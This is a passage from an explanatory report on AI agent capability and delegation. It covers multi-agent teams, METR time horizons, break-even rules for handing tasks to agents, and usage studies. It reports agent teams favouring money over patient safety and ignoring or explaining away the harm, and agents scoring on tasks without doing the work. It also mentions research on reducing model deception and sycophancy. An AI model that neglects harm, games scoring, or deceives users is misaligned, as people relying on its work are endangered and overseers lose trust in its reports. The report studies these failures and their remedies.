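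Teams usually chose money more often than single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the strongest model in the study, the sepsis detection rate of the team's programs was 59 percentage points lower than that of the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, recommending news without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A model's results on one task therefore did not reliably predict how a team of its copies would behave on another.

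To find out why, the researchers had a model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the complete sepsis program, noticed that it was missing patients and tried to fix it. Teams did all three less often than single agents. Some agents saw the harm and ignored it, explained it away or treated it as somebody else's responsibility. Across the five models, single agents caught 24 percentage points more cases than teams, but the difference fell to 4 points after the researchers adjusted for testing, noticing and trying to fix the problem. This *diffusion of responsibility* seems to account for most of the gap on the sepsis task, although the model that labeled the transcripts knew how each run had turned out, which could have biased its labels. The link was much weaker on the news task.

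If each agent keeps to its assigned part of the ticket shop, one might build the refund page and another the connection to the payment company, while nobody tries to get a refund. Keeping to an assigned part is still often sensible, since an agent that rewrites other agents' work can also do damage.

Adding a group chat, reviews by colleagues or the manager, or reviews focused on safety didn't reliably help. Telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for safety didn't close the sepsis gap either. In the most reliable remedy, the manager wrote a document setting out what safety required of the whole system and made one programmer responsible for it, with permission to change anybody's code. The share of sepsis cases caught was then 32 percentage points higher than with an ordinary team. Making one programmer responsible seems to have helped mainly because someone then tested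 and repaired the complete program, while the document made agents more cautious in their own parts.

A similar remedy worked outside programming. When teams running on Opus 4.1 wrote consulting proposals, some for ethically dubious clients, another model scored their proposals lower on ethics than a single agent's. Adding an independent ethics lead with authority over the team raised the scores above the single agent's. Most of the other models started with a smaller gap between teams and single agents on this task.

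## How long a task can agents now finish without help?

In March 2025, the best agent METR had tested could complete about half of the software tasks that take a skilled person an hour. By November 2026, public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). Yet in October 2026, when OpenAI's researchers delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents finished only 46% without intervention (OpenAI, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, 2026).

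An agent should usually complete the ticket shop's ten-hour payment job according to METR's figure, but usually fail according to OpenAI's. METR gives agents well-specified tasks that software can score, while OpenAI's researchers give them whatever work they need done.

### From human timings to a time horizon

METR first times its contractors, who work as fast as they can. They have about five years of relevant experience on average and generally get the same instructions as the agents. METR then takes the geometric mean of their successful times. If two programmers repair the refund code in two hours and eight hours, the geometric mean is the square root of 2 × 8, or four hours, while the ordinary average would be five. For tasks without reliable human times, METR uses expert estimates or how long people took when they checked the task for faults.

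To test an agent, METR first tries the new model on a small practice set to find a harness that suits it, then has it attempt every task in the main set six times, within token and time limits. Software scores the results. Agents can sometimes get the points without doing the work, so language models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, and several people review them before the scores become final.

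METR then fits a curve that predicts an agent's success rate from a task's length. The curve is logistic, which means that success starts near 100% on very short tasks and falls toward zero on very long ones:

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs to do the task, and h is the 50% horizon, the value of t at which the success rate is one half. The exponent β sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the task length at which (t/h)^β equals one quarter.

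On METR's original set of tasks, GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, according to figures collected in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). These two points determine the whole curve, with β at about 0.81. The table compares this curve with the half-life model.

| Time a person needs | GPT-5 on METR's curve | With a constant failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 89% | 95% |
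| 25 minutes | 80% | 88% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 26% | 9% |

If GPT-5 failed at a constant rate, as the half-life model assumes, its 80% horizon would be 44 minutes. The measured figure is slightly more than half that, because GPT-5 failed short tasks more often than the model predicts. It also did better than predicted on long tasks.

A mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce this pattern, and METR's repeated runs show clear signs of one. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always passed about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every attempt had been a coin flip, all six attempts would have ended the same way on only about 3% of tasks. A 50% horizon therefore mostly means that the agent can do some tasks of that length and can't do others, rather than that it has an even chance on each.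 A developer who knows which tasks the agent can do can delegate longer jobs than the average suggests, and can stop paying for retries of jobs it will never finish.

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* argues that the 80% horizon is more useful than the 50% horizon for deciding how much work to hand over without review. If a model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours fails at a constant rate, its 80% horizon is 8.7 hours. But if the 50% horizon is still four to six times as long as the 80% horizon, as in METR's early 2025 results, the model can do only 4.5 to 7 hours of work at 80% reliability, and the payment job would be slightly too long for it.

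Many users would want agents to succeed more than 80% of the time, but METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would require many more tasks, nearly all of them very short, and a few broken tasks would distort the result. If scoring faults made 2% of the tasks impossible, even a perfect agent couldn't reach 99%.

### How firm is the 27-hour figure?

According to Kinniment and colleagues, time horizons are now doubling about every 3.6 months. At that pace they grow tenfold in a year, compared with slightly more than threefold when they doubled every seven months. Forecasters rely heavily on this trend. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, calling METR's test "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs."

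By early 2026, METR's test had barely enough long tasks to measure the best models. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of those and used estimates for the other 26. METR then measured a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the specific number shouldn't be taken literally. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that set of tasks.

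*You're gonna need a bigger boat* makes the harsher criticism that the intervals are too wide to separate models whose abilities plainly differ. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out 15 months after GPT-4 and was, according to the post, obviously more capable, but their intervals overlap substantially. This is a good reason to ignore small differences between two recent models, but it matters less for the trend over several years, in which horizons have grown from seconds to hours.

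Long tasks are scarce partly because timing people on them is expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost over a million dollars. METR's November update still added tasks that should take people far longer than those in the original set, along with more open-ended ones.

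Changing the tasks also changes the measurement. When METR moved from 170 tasks to 228 in January 2026, GPT-5's horizon rose from 2 hours 18 minutes to 3 hours 34 minutes, while that of one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, though neither model had changed. METR thought the added tasks probably had a slightly different spread of difficulty. Because the horizons of recent models rose and those of older ones fell, the estimated doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131.

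So the 12 hours of early 2026 and the 27 hours of November can't be compared directly to measure nine months of progress. In January, Cotra guessed that the best horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, but by March considered these forecasts much too conservative. The November figure is close to the original guess, but METR obtained it on harder tasks than the ones the guess was about.

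The human timings also have problems. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* to see how much these problems matter. One is that METR averages only successful attempts. Suppose four programmers try to repair the accounts code, and two finish in three hours while two give up after eight. METR would record a three-hour task, although the typical programmer evidently needs longer, so an agent that completes it gets too little credit. Accounting for failed attempts raised the models' horizons by 28% to 47%.

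METR points to a bias in the other direction, since contractors new to a project are probably slower than an expert who knows it. Nobody has established which bias is larger.

People also vary widely in speed. ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between individuals would move every horizon up or down by a factor of 2.3. With an error that size in the new tasks, the true value of a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

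The doubling time was much more stable, changing by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Doubling all the human times would double all the horizons but leave the doubling time unchanged. The doubling time would change, however, if the error grew with the length of the task. For example, METR may have given its hardest tasks to its strongest contractors, who finished them unusually fast. The long tasks would then look shorter than they are, and real progress would be faster than METR's estimate. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this without more data and has asked METR for it.

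### Passing tests and being accepted

METR says its tasks are much cleaner than most paid work, which depends on earlier conversations, involves other people and often can't be scored by a program. In its research, agents did worse on messier tasks, and their performance dropped substantially when METR judged the whole result instead of running an automatic check.

Programming has this problem too. According to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), software maintainers, who decide which changes a project accepts, rejected half of the changes that had passed the tests in SWE-bench. They objected to the code's quality and to violations of the project's conventions. In the ticket shop, an agent might pass all forty tests by copying the refund calculation into three files. The refunds would be right, but the next programmer to change the booking fee would have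 to find all three copies.

Rejections by maintainers could shorten an agent's time horizon drastically. If maintainers reject half of all passing changes, whatever the length of the task, then an agent that passes every test still gets only half its work accepted, and it has no 80% time horizon for acceptable code. But some rejected work is still usable, since the maintainer may ask for something the agent can fix in minutes. A project can also turn some of its conventions into automatic checks, so that the agent finds violations before a person reviews the change.

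METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) examined how far the trend extends beyond software. It applied a rougher version of the method to other tests, including self-driving and operating a computer, often with weaker data, and found similar exponential growth but very different horizons. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude, and a horizon two orders of magnitude below 27 hours would be about 16 minutes.

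### Work that researchers really delegated

OpenAI's figures come from messier work than METR's, though still from AI research. Agents finished 23% of the delegated two-to-four-hour tasks without intervention in March 2026 and 46% in October. If we treat every task as three hours long and assume a constant failure rate, the half-life rises from about 1.4 hours to 2.7, nearly doubling in seven months. Doubling every 3.6 months would have almost quadrupled it. The conversion is crude, but it suggests that agents have improved more slowly at this work than on METR's tasks.

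Success rates differed widely by type of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs, which involve watching a model's training for signs of trouble. They succeeded at 25% of complex coding tasks on inference, the software that runs a finished model. An overall success rate therefore depends heavily on which tasks people delegate. If a fifth of the tasks were checks and the rest were inference coding, agents would succeed at 36% overall. If half were checks, the same agents would succeed at 52%.

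OpenAI's researchers changed what they delegated. An earlier account, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), describes notable growth between January and August in the use of agents for technical help and for monitoring runs. If monitoring grew faster than other work, the success rate would rise even if the agents didn't improve. But the researchers also began delegating longer and higher-level tasks, which would lower it. Comparing only tasks of two to four hours removes most of the effect of length, though a three-hour coding task in October may still have been harder than one in March.

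For the figures in that earlier account, an AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and task length was an estimate of how long a person would need. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, which can greatly affect the success rate. Suppose researchers delegate 100 tasks and the classifier can settle only 70 of them, of which 32 succeeded. The reported success rate is 46%, but the true rate could be from 32% to 62%. The excluded tasks are also likely to include many whose results are hard to judge, so the remaining sample has a larger share of work that is easy to check.

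Even among successful four-to-eight-hour tasks, over half in the six months before September involved at least one human intervention. OpenAI announced in the same account that it had built an automated "research intern", able to carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. That is compatible with a 46% success rate on much shorter tasks, because the intern works under human direction, while the 46% counts only tasks that agents finished without such direction. The 46% is the relevant number for someone who wants to leave an agent alone for the afternoon.

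*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses data from OpenAI and Google to argue that METR-style extrapolations greatly exaggerate what agents can do in real work. Naam estimates that the best models in September 2026 had a METR-style 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, 133 times the figure inside OpenAI, which implies about 12 minutes there. The figure at Google was about nine minutes.

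Much of that ratio comes from the extrapolation. Naam derived the 26.7 hours from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one score. METR's November figure of 27 hours is a 50% horizon, and the matching 80% horizon is probably between four and a half and seven hours. Even compared with that range, OpenAI's 12 minutes is roughly 20 to 35 times shorter. Naam's comparison for the same models is similar, at 33 times.

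The 80% horizon of 12 minutes is also far below the 52 minutes that a constant failure rate would predict from a half-life of 2.7 hours. Agents apparently fail a fair number of even the short tasks that researchers give them. Some of those tasks may be impossible, an objection that Naam's article discusses. A researcher might ask for a result that the data can't support or refer to a file that no longer exists. If 15% of requests were like this, an agent would have to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. METR removes such tasks when it finds them, but people who delegate real work will keep making impossible requests, and the time an agent spends on them is still wasted.

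### Work that nobody can score automatically

The fastest progress has come where answers are easy to check. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found an acceleration on three measures, concentrated in programming and mathematics. AI companies had targeted those fields, which suit reinforcement learning because answers can be checked automatically. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to verify.

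Research contains both kinds of work. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that did alignment research at Anthropic, trying to make AI models behave as their developers intend. The agents reduced ten failures, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), in small open models. Their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. This was real research, but somebody else had already decided which failures mattered and how to measure them. An agent in that position can try a method, see whether the model deceives less often, and try something else, much as the refund agent did with its tests.

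Agents did much worse when that decision was the task. For its November update, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report by MIT Technology Review. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues did find that models were improving on hard-to-score tasks. But no one can yet express the weakness as a time horizon, the task length at which agents succeed half the time, because METR found no successes in designing useful evaluations.

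*TASTE*, by Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), tests a model's judgment by having it choose the better of two AI safety research proposals and comparing its choices with experts' labels. Over 92 pairs, the best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for people. Guessing would average 50% and usually score between 40% and 60% on so few pairs, so the best model's result was barely distinguishable from chance. Sarah Wang repeated the test with newer models in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (2026). Two scored near chance and one below it, so greater general ability had not brought better agreement with the experts.

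The experts' labels are less reliable than a test suite, since other people would disagree with them on nearly a quarter of the pairs. A model could have good judgment that differs from theirs. Showing this would require carrying out both proposals in a pair to see which produced more, which could take months and might still not settle the question. The same delay makes research judgment hard to train. An agent that repairs refunds learns within seconds whether its edit worked, while one that chooses a research direction may not find out during the run, or at all.

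People at OpenAI still set the research priorities and decide which results to pursue. Very little of what its agents wrote in the first eight months of 2026 was high-level planning. This could be because the agents have poor judgment, or because researchers prefer to make those decisions themselves and never ask the agents to.

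## When does it pay to hand a task to an agent?

An agent that fails more often than it succeeds can still be worth using. OpenAI's agents finished, without intervention, only 46% of the two-to-four-hour tasks that researchers gave them. But suppose a researcher has two three-hour tasks and needs half an hour per task to explain it to an agent and check the result. If the agent gets one right and the researcher does the other by hand, the two tasks take four hours of the researcher's time instead of six.

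### The break-even rule

Let H be the time a person needs to do a task by hand, S the time to specify it for the agent, R the review time, and w the agent's success rate. Assume for now that the reviewer spots every failure and then does the task by hand. Delegating takes S + R every time and another H whenever the agent fails, so the average is

S + R + (1 − w)H

This is less than H, the time without an agent, when

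w > (S + R) / H

A 15-minute fix to the ticket shop might take three minutes to describe and five to review, so delegating it saves time only if the agent succeeds more than 53% of the time. An eight-hour feature might take 15 minutes to describe and an hour to review, so a 16% success rate is enough. The threshold is lower because the feature takes 32 times as long to build as the fix but only about nine times as long to describe and review.

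Agents also fail more often on longer tasks. The table combines both effects for an agent with a ten-hour half-life, using guesses for the time spent specifying and reviewing.

| Time by hand | Specifying and reviewing | Success needed | Success expected | Average human time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 8 minutes | 53% | 98% | 7 minutes |
| 2 hours | 25 minutes | 21% | 87% | 1 hour 19 minutes |
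| 8 hours | 75 minutes | 16% | 57% | 3 hours 21 minutes |
| 20 hours | 2.5 hours | 13% | 25% | 2 hours 30 minutes |
| 40 hours | 5 hours | 13% | 6% | loses 2 hours 30 minutes |

Of these, delegating the eight-hour task saves the most time, although the agent fails at it in 43% of attempts. The agent almost always succeeds at the 15-minute task, but there is hardly any work to save. Delegating the 40-hour job as a single task loses time, but if the job splits cleanly into five eight-hour pieces, each with its own review, delegating it saves almost 17 hours.

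A developer can save even more time by knowing which tasks suit the agent. Suppose that of three two-hour tasks, the agent always succeeds at one, always fails at another and succeeds at the third half the time, which is roughly the mix METR found for GPT-5. If each delegated task takes 40 minutes to specify and review, delegating all three saves an hour on average. Delegating only the two tasks the agent can complete saves an average of an hour and 40 minutes.

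The rule also treats failed work as worthless, which often understates its value. If the developer could repair a failed eight-hour task in four hours, delegating would save time even if the agent failed every time. Sometimes, though, fixing code that looks plausible but is wrong takes longer than writing it from scratch.

### Failures that slip through

Reviewers miss things. Let m be the share of failures that the review misses, and L the human time each of those costs later. The average human time becomes

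S + R + (1 − w) × ((1 − m)H + mL)

With an agent that succeeds half the time, the eight-hour task takes 5.25 hours on average if the review catches every failure. If the review misses one failure in five, and each missed failure adds 40 hours, perhaps because the shop spends a week refunding the wrong customers, the average rises to 8.45 hours, which is longer than the developer would take alone. For the developer to break even, the agent now has to succeed 53% of the time instead of 16%.

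A more thorough review can make delegation worthwhile. If a second hour of review reduced the misses from one in five to one in twenty, the average would fall to about seven hours. With these numbers, skipping the original one-hour review saves time only if the agent succeeds more than 96% of the time, and METR can't reliably measure success rates that high.

People make undetected mistakes too, so comparing an agent's errors with flawless human work makes delegation look worse than it is. If the developer's own version of the feature is wrong one time in twenty, with the same 40-hour consequence, doing it by hand takes ten hours on average, counting those mistakes. Delegating, with the one-hour review that misses a fifth of failures, then takes 9.25 hours on average, so it saves time again.

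The miss rate m and the damage L are the hardest quantities here to estimate, because nobody records a missed failure until it does harm.

### Paying for the agent

Delegating a task takes money for computing as well as human time. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord used a METR chart of task length against spending to estimate what agents cost for each hour the task would take a person. By this measure, an agent that uses $26 of computing on a task that takes a person two hours costs $13 an hour, however long the agent takes.

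A human software engineer cost about $120 an hour on the chart. At the task lengths where they were cheapest, Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost 40 cents an hour and OpenAI's o3 cost $40. Costs rose steeply near the limit of what a model could do. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 on two-hour tasks. At its full horizon of an hour and a half, o3 cost $350 an hour and still failed half the time.

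To include this in the break-even rule, divide the agent's hourly cost c by the human's hourly cost W and add the result to the success rate needed:

w > (S + R) / H + c / W

For the eight-hour task, the minimum success rate at which delegation pays stays at about 16% if the agent costs 40 cents an hour. It rises to 26% at $13 an hour, and at $120 an hour delegation doesn't pay at any success rate.

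Ord considered this moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially along with time horizons, which would make METR's trend a poor guide to what is affordable. But the prices for the OpenAI models were estimates based on the older o1 and might have been several times too high. The method can also exaggerate what a typical task costs. A generous spending limit lengthens the measured horizon by letting the agent finish some very long tasks, but dividing that limit by the horizon treats every task as if it used the whole budget.

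The models on the chart are also from 2025 or earlier. More recently, the music production program built by Anthropic's harness cost $124, about the price of one hour of the engineer's time in Ord's comparison. Running costs are more likely to determine whether delegation pays when a harness makes many attempts or uses many agents.

### The same calculation across 44 occupations

OpenAI had already applied nearly the same rule outside software. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote tasks based on their own work in 44 occupations, including law, nursing and retail. Other experts in each field then compared the models' work with a human professional's, without being told which was which. On average, each of the 220 tasks in the main comparison took a professional 404 minutes, and reviewing a model's version took 109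 minutes.

In the paper's "try, then fix" calculation, an expert has the model do the task once, reviews the result, and does the work by hand if it isn't good enough. This takes M + R + (1 − w)H on average, where M is the model's running time. The formula is the break-even rule with M in place of S. Since the models took only a few minutes, they needed to succeed about 27% or 28% of the time to break even.

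| Model | Work judged better than the expert's | Speed with one try | Speed with unlimited tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 0.87 times | 0.46 times |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| o3 | 35.2% | 1.08 times | 1.28 times |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 1.12 times | 1.39 times |

GPT-5 produced its work 90 times as fast as an expert working alone, but after review and rework it saved only about 44 of the expert's 404 minutes. Using GPT-4o made experts slower than working alone, and repeated attempts with it slowed them further.

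Each new attempt takes M + R and saves H with probability w, so w has to meet the same threshold as on the first attempt. Patwardhan and colleagues kept w constant across attempts, though they suspected it would rise in practice because a professional would correct the instructions after each failure. But Stroebl and colleagues found that the tasks left over after a failed attempt tend to be harder, which lowers w. Someone using GPT-5 on these tasks should stop once the next attempt seems less than 28% likely to succeed.

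The calculation counts the model's work as a success only if it beats an experienced professional's, which is a very high bar. When other experts graded the GPT-5 work that had lost to the human version, they most often called it acceptable but weaker, and they rated about 29% of it bad or catastrophic. So at most about 18% of all GPT-5's output was unfit for use. If the expert had to redo only that share, the average task would take about three hours instead of nearly seven.

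About 3% of the losses were catastrophic, such as a wrong diagnosis or a recommendation to commit fraud, and the calculation leaves out the harm from such mistakes. If reviewers missed one in five of them, each miss would have to do harm equivalent to about 200 hours of work to cancel out GPT-5's 44-minute saving. Harm on that scale is easily possible from a wrong diagnosis but unlikely from a misjudged slide deck.

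The calculation also leaves out S, because the tasks came with complete instructions. When the researchers cut the prompts to 42% of their original length, GPT-5 did worse and had trouble inferring the missing context. A manager who saves twenty minutes by writing a vaguer request may get a lower success rate.

These models are old, and better ones should save more time. But as long as each review takes 109 minutes, even a perfect model that worked instantly could make the expert only 3.7 times as fast.

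### When checking is almost free

Some results take no expert time to review. In September 2026 Stephen Weis, a researcher at Anthropic, factored RSA-896, a 270-digit number from a set of public challenges that test RSA encryption. RSA is secure only if nobody can find the two prime numbers that multiply to give a public number, but anyone can check a proposed pair by multiplying them. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that Weis used Claude to adapt existing factoring software to run on GPUs, the chips that also run AI models. The job took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, equivalent to about 1,100 GPUs running the whole time. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that the chips would otherwise have been idle and that this was the second factoring record in 16 days.

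*RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gives only the number and its two factors, each 135 digits long. Anyone can multiply the factors and compare the result with the number, which takes a computer a fraction of a second and requires no trust in Claude, the software or Weis. Checking takes practically no time and has practically no chance of missing an error, so asking an agent can be worth the human effort even if it is unlikely to succeed.

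At an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, 30 GPU-years of computing would cost over half a million dollars. A fault in the adapted software might have wasted all ten days of computing before the multiplication exposed it. Smaller test runs protect against this, so they are worth doing even though checking the final answer takes almost no computing.

The multiplication also verifies only these two factors. To use the adapted software on other numbers, a team would still have to test it or read the code.

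The *GDPval* tasks are at the other extreme. Reviewers spent nearly two hours on each, and two experts still agreed on which piece of work was better only 71% of the time. Longer reviews might not help much, because some of the disagreement is about style and relevance, where experts can reasonably differ.

How long it takes to check an agent's work can even depend on what the agent reports. Suppose the ticket company asks an agent to look for security holes. If the agent finds one, it can demonstrate the hole by breaking into a copy of the shop, and a developer can confirm the break-in within minutes. If the agent reports no holes, the developer would have to repeat the search to be confident there are none.

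### One check for several stages

A long job raises the further question of how often to check. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, developed an economic theory of this. They divide work into stages, such as fetching data, analyzing it and drafting a report. (Their word is "steps", but each one can contain many actions by an agent.) If AI does several stages in a row, a person can check only the last one's output and have the AI repeat the whole chain whenever something is wrong. If one check takes t minutes and the stages succeed with probabilities q₁ to qₙ, the average human time is

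t / (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ)

The denominator is the chance that every stage goes right, the same product of probabilities that makes long tasks fail. Here a failure means another check instead of a ruined job. The numbers below come from one of the paper's examples, with the units treated as minutes and labels added for illustration.

| Stage | Time by hand | Time to specify and check AI's work once | AI success rate |
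|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch the data | 25 | 25 | 95% |
| Analyze it | 6 | 3.5 | 30% |
| Draft the report | 8 | 4 | 90% |

If each stage is assigned separately, the human should do the first two and AI should draft the report, which takes 35.4 minutes. Giving all three stages to AI takes 15.6 minutes, even though the chain succeeds only 26% of the time. The worker has to check the report about four times, but each check takes four minutes, and the chain replaces 31 minutes of manual work. AI should therefore do the analysis too, even though it does it badly, because having a human do that middle stage would break the chain and bring back the time-consuming work on the first stage.

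Handing the chain to AI is no longer worthwhile if AI is unreliable enough at one stage. If its success rate on the analysis fell from 30% to 10%, the chain would take 47 minutes, and the first two stages would go back to the human.

The order of the stages also matters, even when the number of tasks AI can do stays the same. Demirer and colleagues give an example with two stages that AI does fairly well, at 70% each, and two that it does badly. If the good and bad stages alternate, AI isn't worth using, and the job takes 28 minutes by hand. If the two good stages are next to each other, one check covers both, and the total falls to about 24 minutes.

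The gains can therefore come in jumps as AI improves. In a two-stage example, raising an index of AI quality from 0.5 to 0.92 cuts human time from 14 minutes to just over 10, while AI does only the easy stage. At about 0.92, chaining both stages becomes worthwhile, and raising the index from there to 1 cuts the time to 4 minutes. A company could see little benefit from several new models and then a large benefit from the next.

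The theory's weak point is its assumption that a four-minute check of the finished report reveals any mistake in the data, and that the worker never accepts a bad chain. If the worker accepted one in five bad results, the chain in the example would appear to take even less time, about ten minutes, but 37% of the accepted reports would be wrong. Chaining also assumes that AI will eventually succeed if it keeps trying, which isn't true of tasks it always fails. However, automatic tests between stages let an agent repair its mistakes, so a chain can succeed more often than you would expect from the single-attempt rates, without more human checks.

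Demirer and colleagues compared the theory with records of which work tasks people use Claude for. They took the order of tasks partly from documented business processes and partly from a language model. AI tasks appeared next to each other far more often than they would by chance. The same kind of task was also more likely to be done with AI when neighboring tasks were, and people used AI less in workflows where suitable tasks were scattered. The theory predicts these patterns, but neighboring tasks may also go to AI because the same worker likes using it or because their files are already in a form it can read.

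### When poor work stays in the product

When a chain of tasks includes a good check, AI's mistakes waste time. Gans and Goldfarb's *O-Ring Automation* (2026) instead studies work in which poor quality stays in the product. The title refers to the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. In such work, the qualities of all the tasks multiply, so one bad part spoils the rest. A worker with fixed hours who hands one task to a machine can spend more time on the others and do them better.

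A worker has eight hours for two tasks. The quality of each task is the share of the eight hours the worker spends on it, and the quality of the finished product is the two multiplied together. With four hours each, both tasks have a quality of 0.5, and the product has a quality of 0.25. If a machine does one task at a quality of only 0.4, the worker can spend all eight hours on the other and raise it to 1. The product's quality rises to 0.4, even though the machine is worse at its task than the worker was. If the machine then takes over the second task as well, also at a quality of 0.4, the product's quality falls to 0.16.

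Automating one task changes whether it pays to automate another, and the last task left to people can become more valuable as machines take over the rest. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that firms may automate several tasks at once even when machines improve gradually, and that workers' income can rise when only some tasks are automated. They also argue that adding up the tasks AI can do overstates how many workers it will displace.

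The two theories can give opposite advice about a task that AI does badly. For the ticket shop, it may be worth letting the agent keep trying to build the refund page if good tests will catch the faults. But if the agent writes an apology to customers who lost money and nobody checks the tone, a mediocre letter goes straight to them, so the developer should use the hours saved on the refund page to write a better one.

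### What people actually hand over

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by 235,000 people, from October 2025 to April 2026. Writing, fixing and testing code made up 56% of sessions. The rest included running software, planning changes, analyzing data and writing documents.

People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take and what would count as finished, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to edit. A typical session had about four prompts, each followed by around ten actions. Claude took about 16 actions per prompt when it made most of the planning decisions, and about eight when the user controlled the execution.

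Over the seven months, fixing broken code fell from 33% of sessions to 19%, while writing and data analysis together doubled to about 20%. Anthropic estimated what each session's work would cost on a freelance marketplace, and the average estimate rose 27%. People may have been delegating bigger tasks as the agent improved, as the break-even rule would predict, but the price estimates are coarse.

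Users who knew more about the subject got more work out of each request. A prompt from a novice led to about five actions and 600 words of output, while one from an expert led to 12 actions and 3,200 words. Novices' sessions reached verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for users at an intermediate level or above. Verified success required evidence such as passing tests or the user's confirmation. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without producing any code 19% of the time, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else.

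Expertise in this study means knowledge of the task, not programming skill. An accountant who can state exactly which rules a script must enforce counts as an expert even without knowing the programming language. In sessions that produced code, people in software occupations had verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for everyone else. The break-even rule may explain why people without programming skills would use agents even at lower success rates. If a lawyer would need three weeks to learn enough to write a script that finds missing clauses in contracts, H is very large, and even a small chance of success justifies spending an hour trying with an agent. But the lawyer can't read the code, so they may miss more of the failures.

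The link between expertise and success is probably somewhat exaggerated, because a model judged both from the same transcript. One sign of expertise was whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user, so a session that went badly could make the user look less competent. Anthropic compared sessions with the same kind of work and similar value, which rules out some other explanations but not this one.

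It's also hard to estimate w from these figures. Among users at an intermediate level or above, around 30% of sessions reached verified success, but over 90% were at least partly successful. Delegating an eight-hour task would save time at either rate if the reviewer caught every failure. With the missed failures described earlier, it would save time at 90% but lose time at 30%. Anthropic also couldn't see whether anyone later used the code.

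### More code than software

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar ones who hadn't, using records from more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Tools that complete a line as the programmer types raised the number of commits (saved changes to the code) by 40%. The cumulative increase reached 140% with interactive agents and 180% with autonomous ones.

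Much less of this reached users. Demirer, Musolff and Yang report that with autonomous agents, the number of projects rose by 50% but releases rose by only 30%. Across four app marketplaces, new apps increased moderately, but total usage didn't rise.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang argue that human work elsewhere in the process limits output. If writing code was originally 36% of the work behind a release and the rest still took as long, writing it 2.8 times as fast would produce 30% more releases, and writing it instantly would produce only 56% more. They estimate that AI and human effort substitute for each other very poorly, with an elasticity of 0.25. If AI effort became 10% cheaper relative to human effort, developers would use only about 2.5% more of it per hour of their own work.

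Part of the gap may arise because harnesses often have agents commit (save a version) after every small change, so the same program can end up with more commits. Release counts also leave out useful work, such as a script that an accountant uses every month and never publishes. Total app usage depends on how much time people spend on their phones and computers, so a better app may take users from an older one without raising the total.

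Still, the break-even rule compares delegating a task with doing it by hand, so it can mislead a developer who counts the hours saved on each task. Many of the tasks people give to agents are ones they would otherwise have skipped. For example, an agent might build the ticket shop a page of seating statistics. This takes half an hour of the developer's time, and doing it by hand would have taken eight hours. By the rule, that saves seven and a half hours, but if nobody looks at the page, the company has lost half an hour.

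## What happens to the work of supervising?

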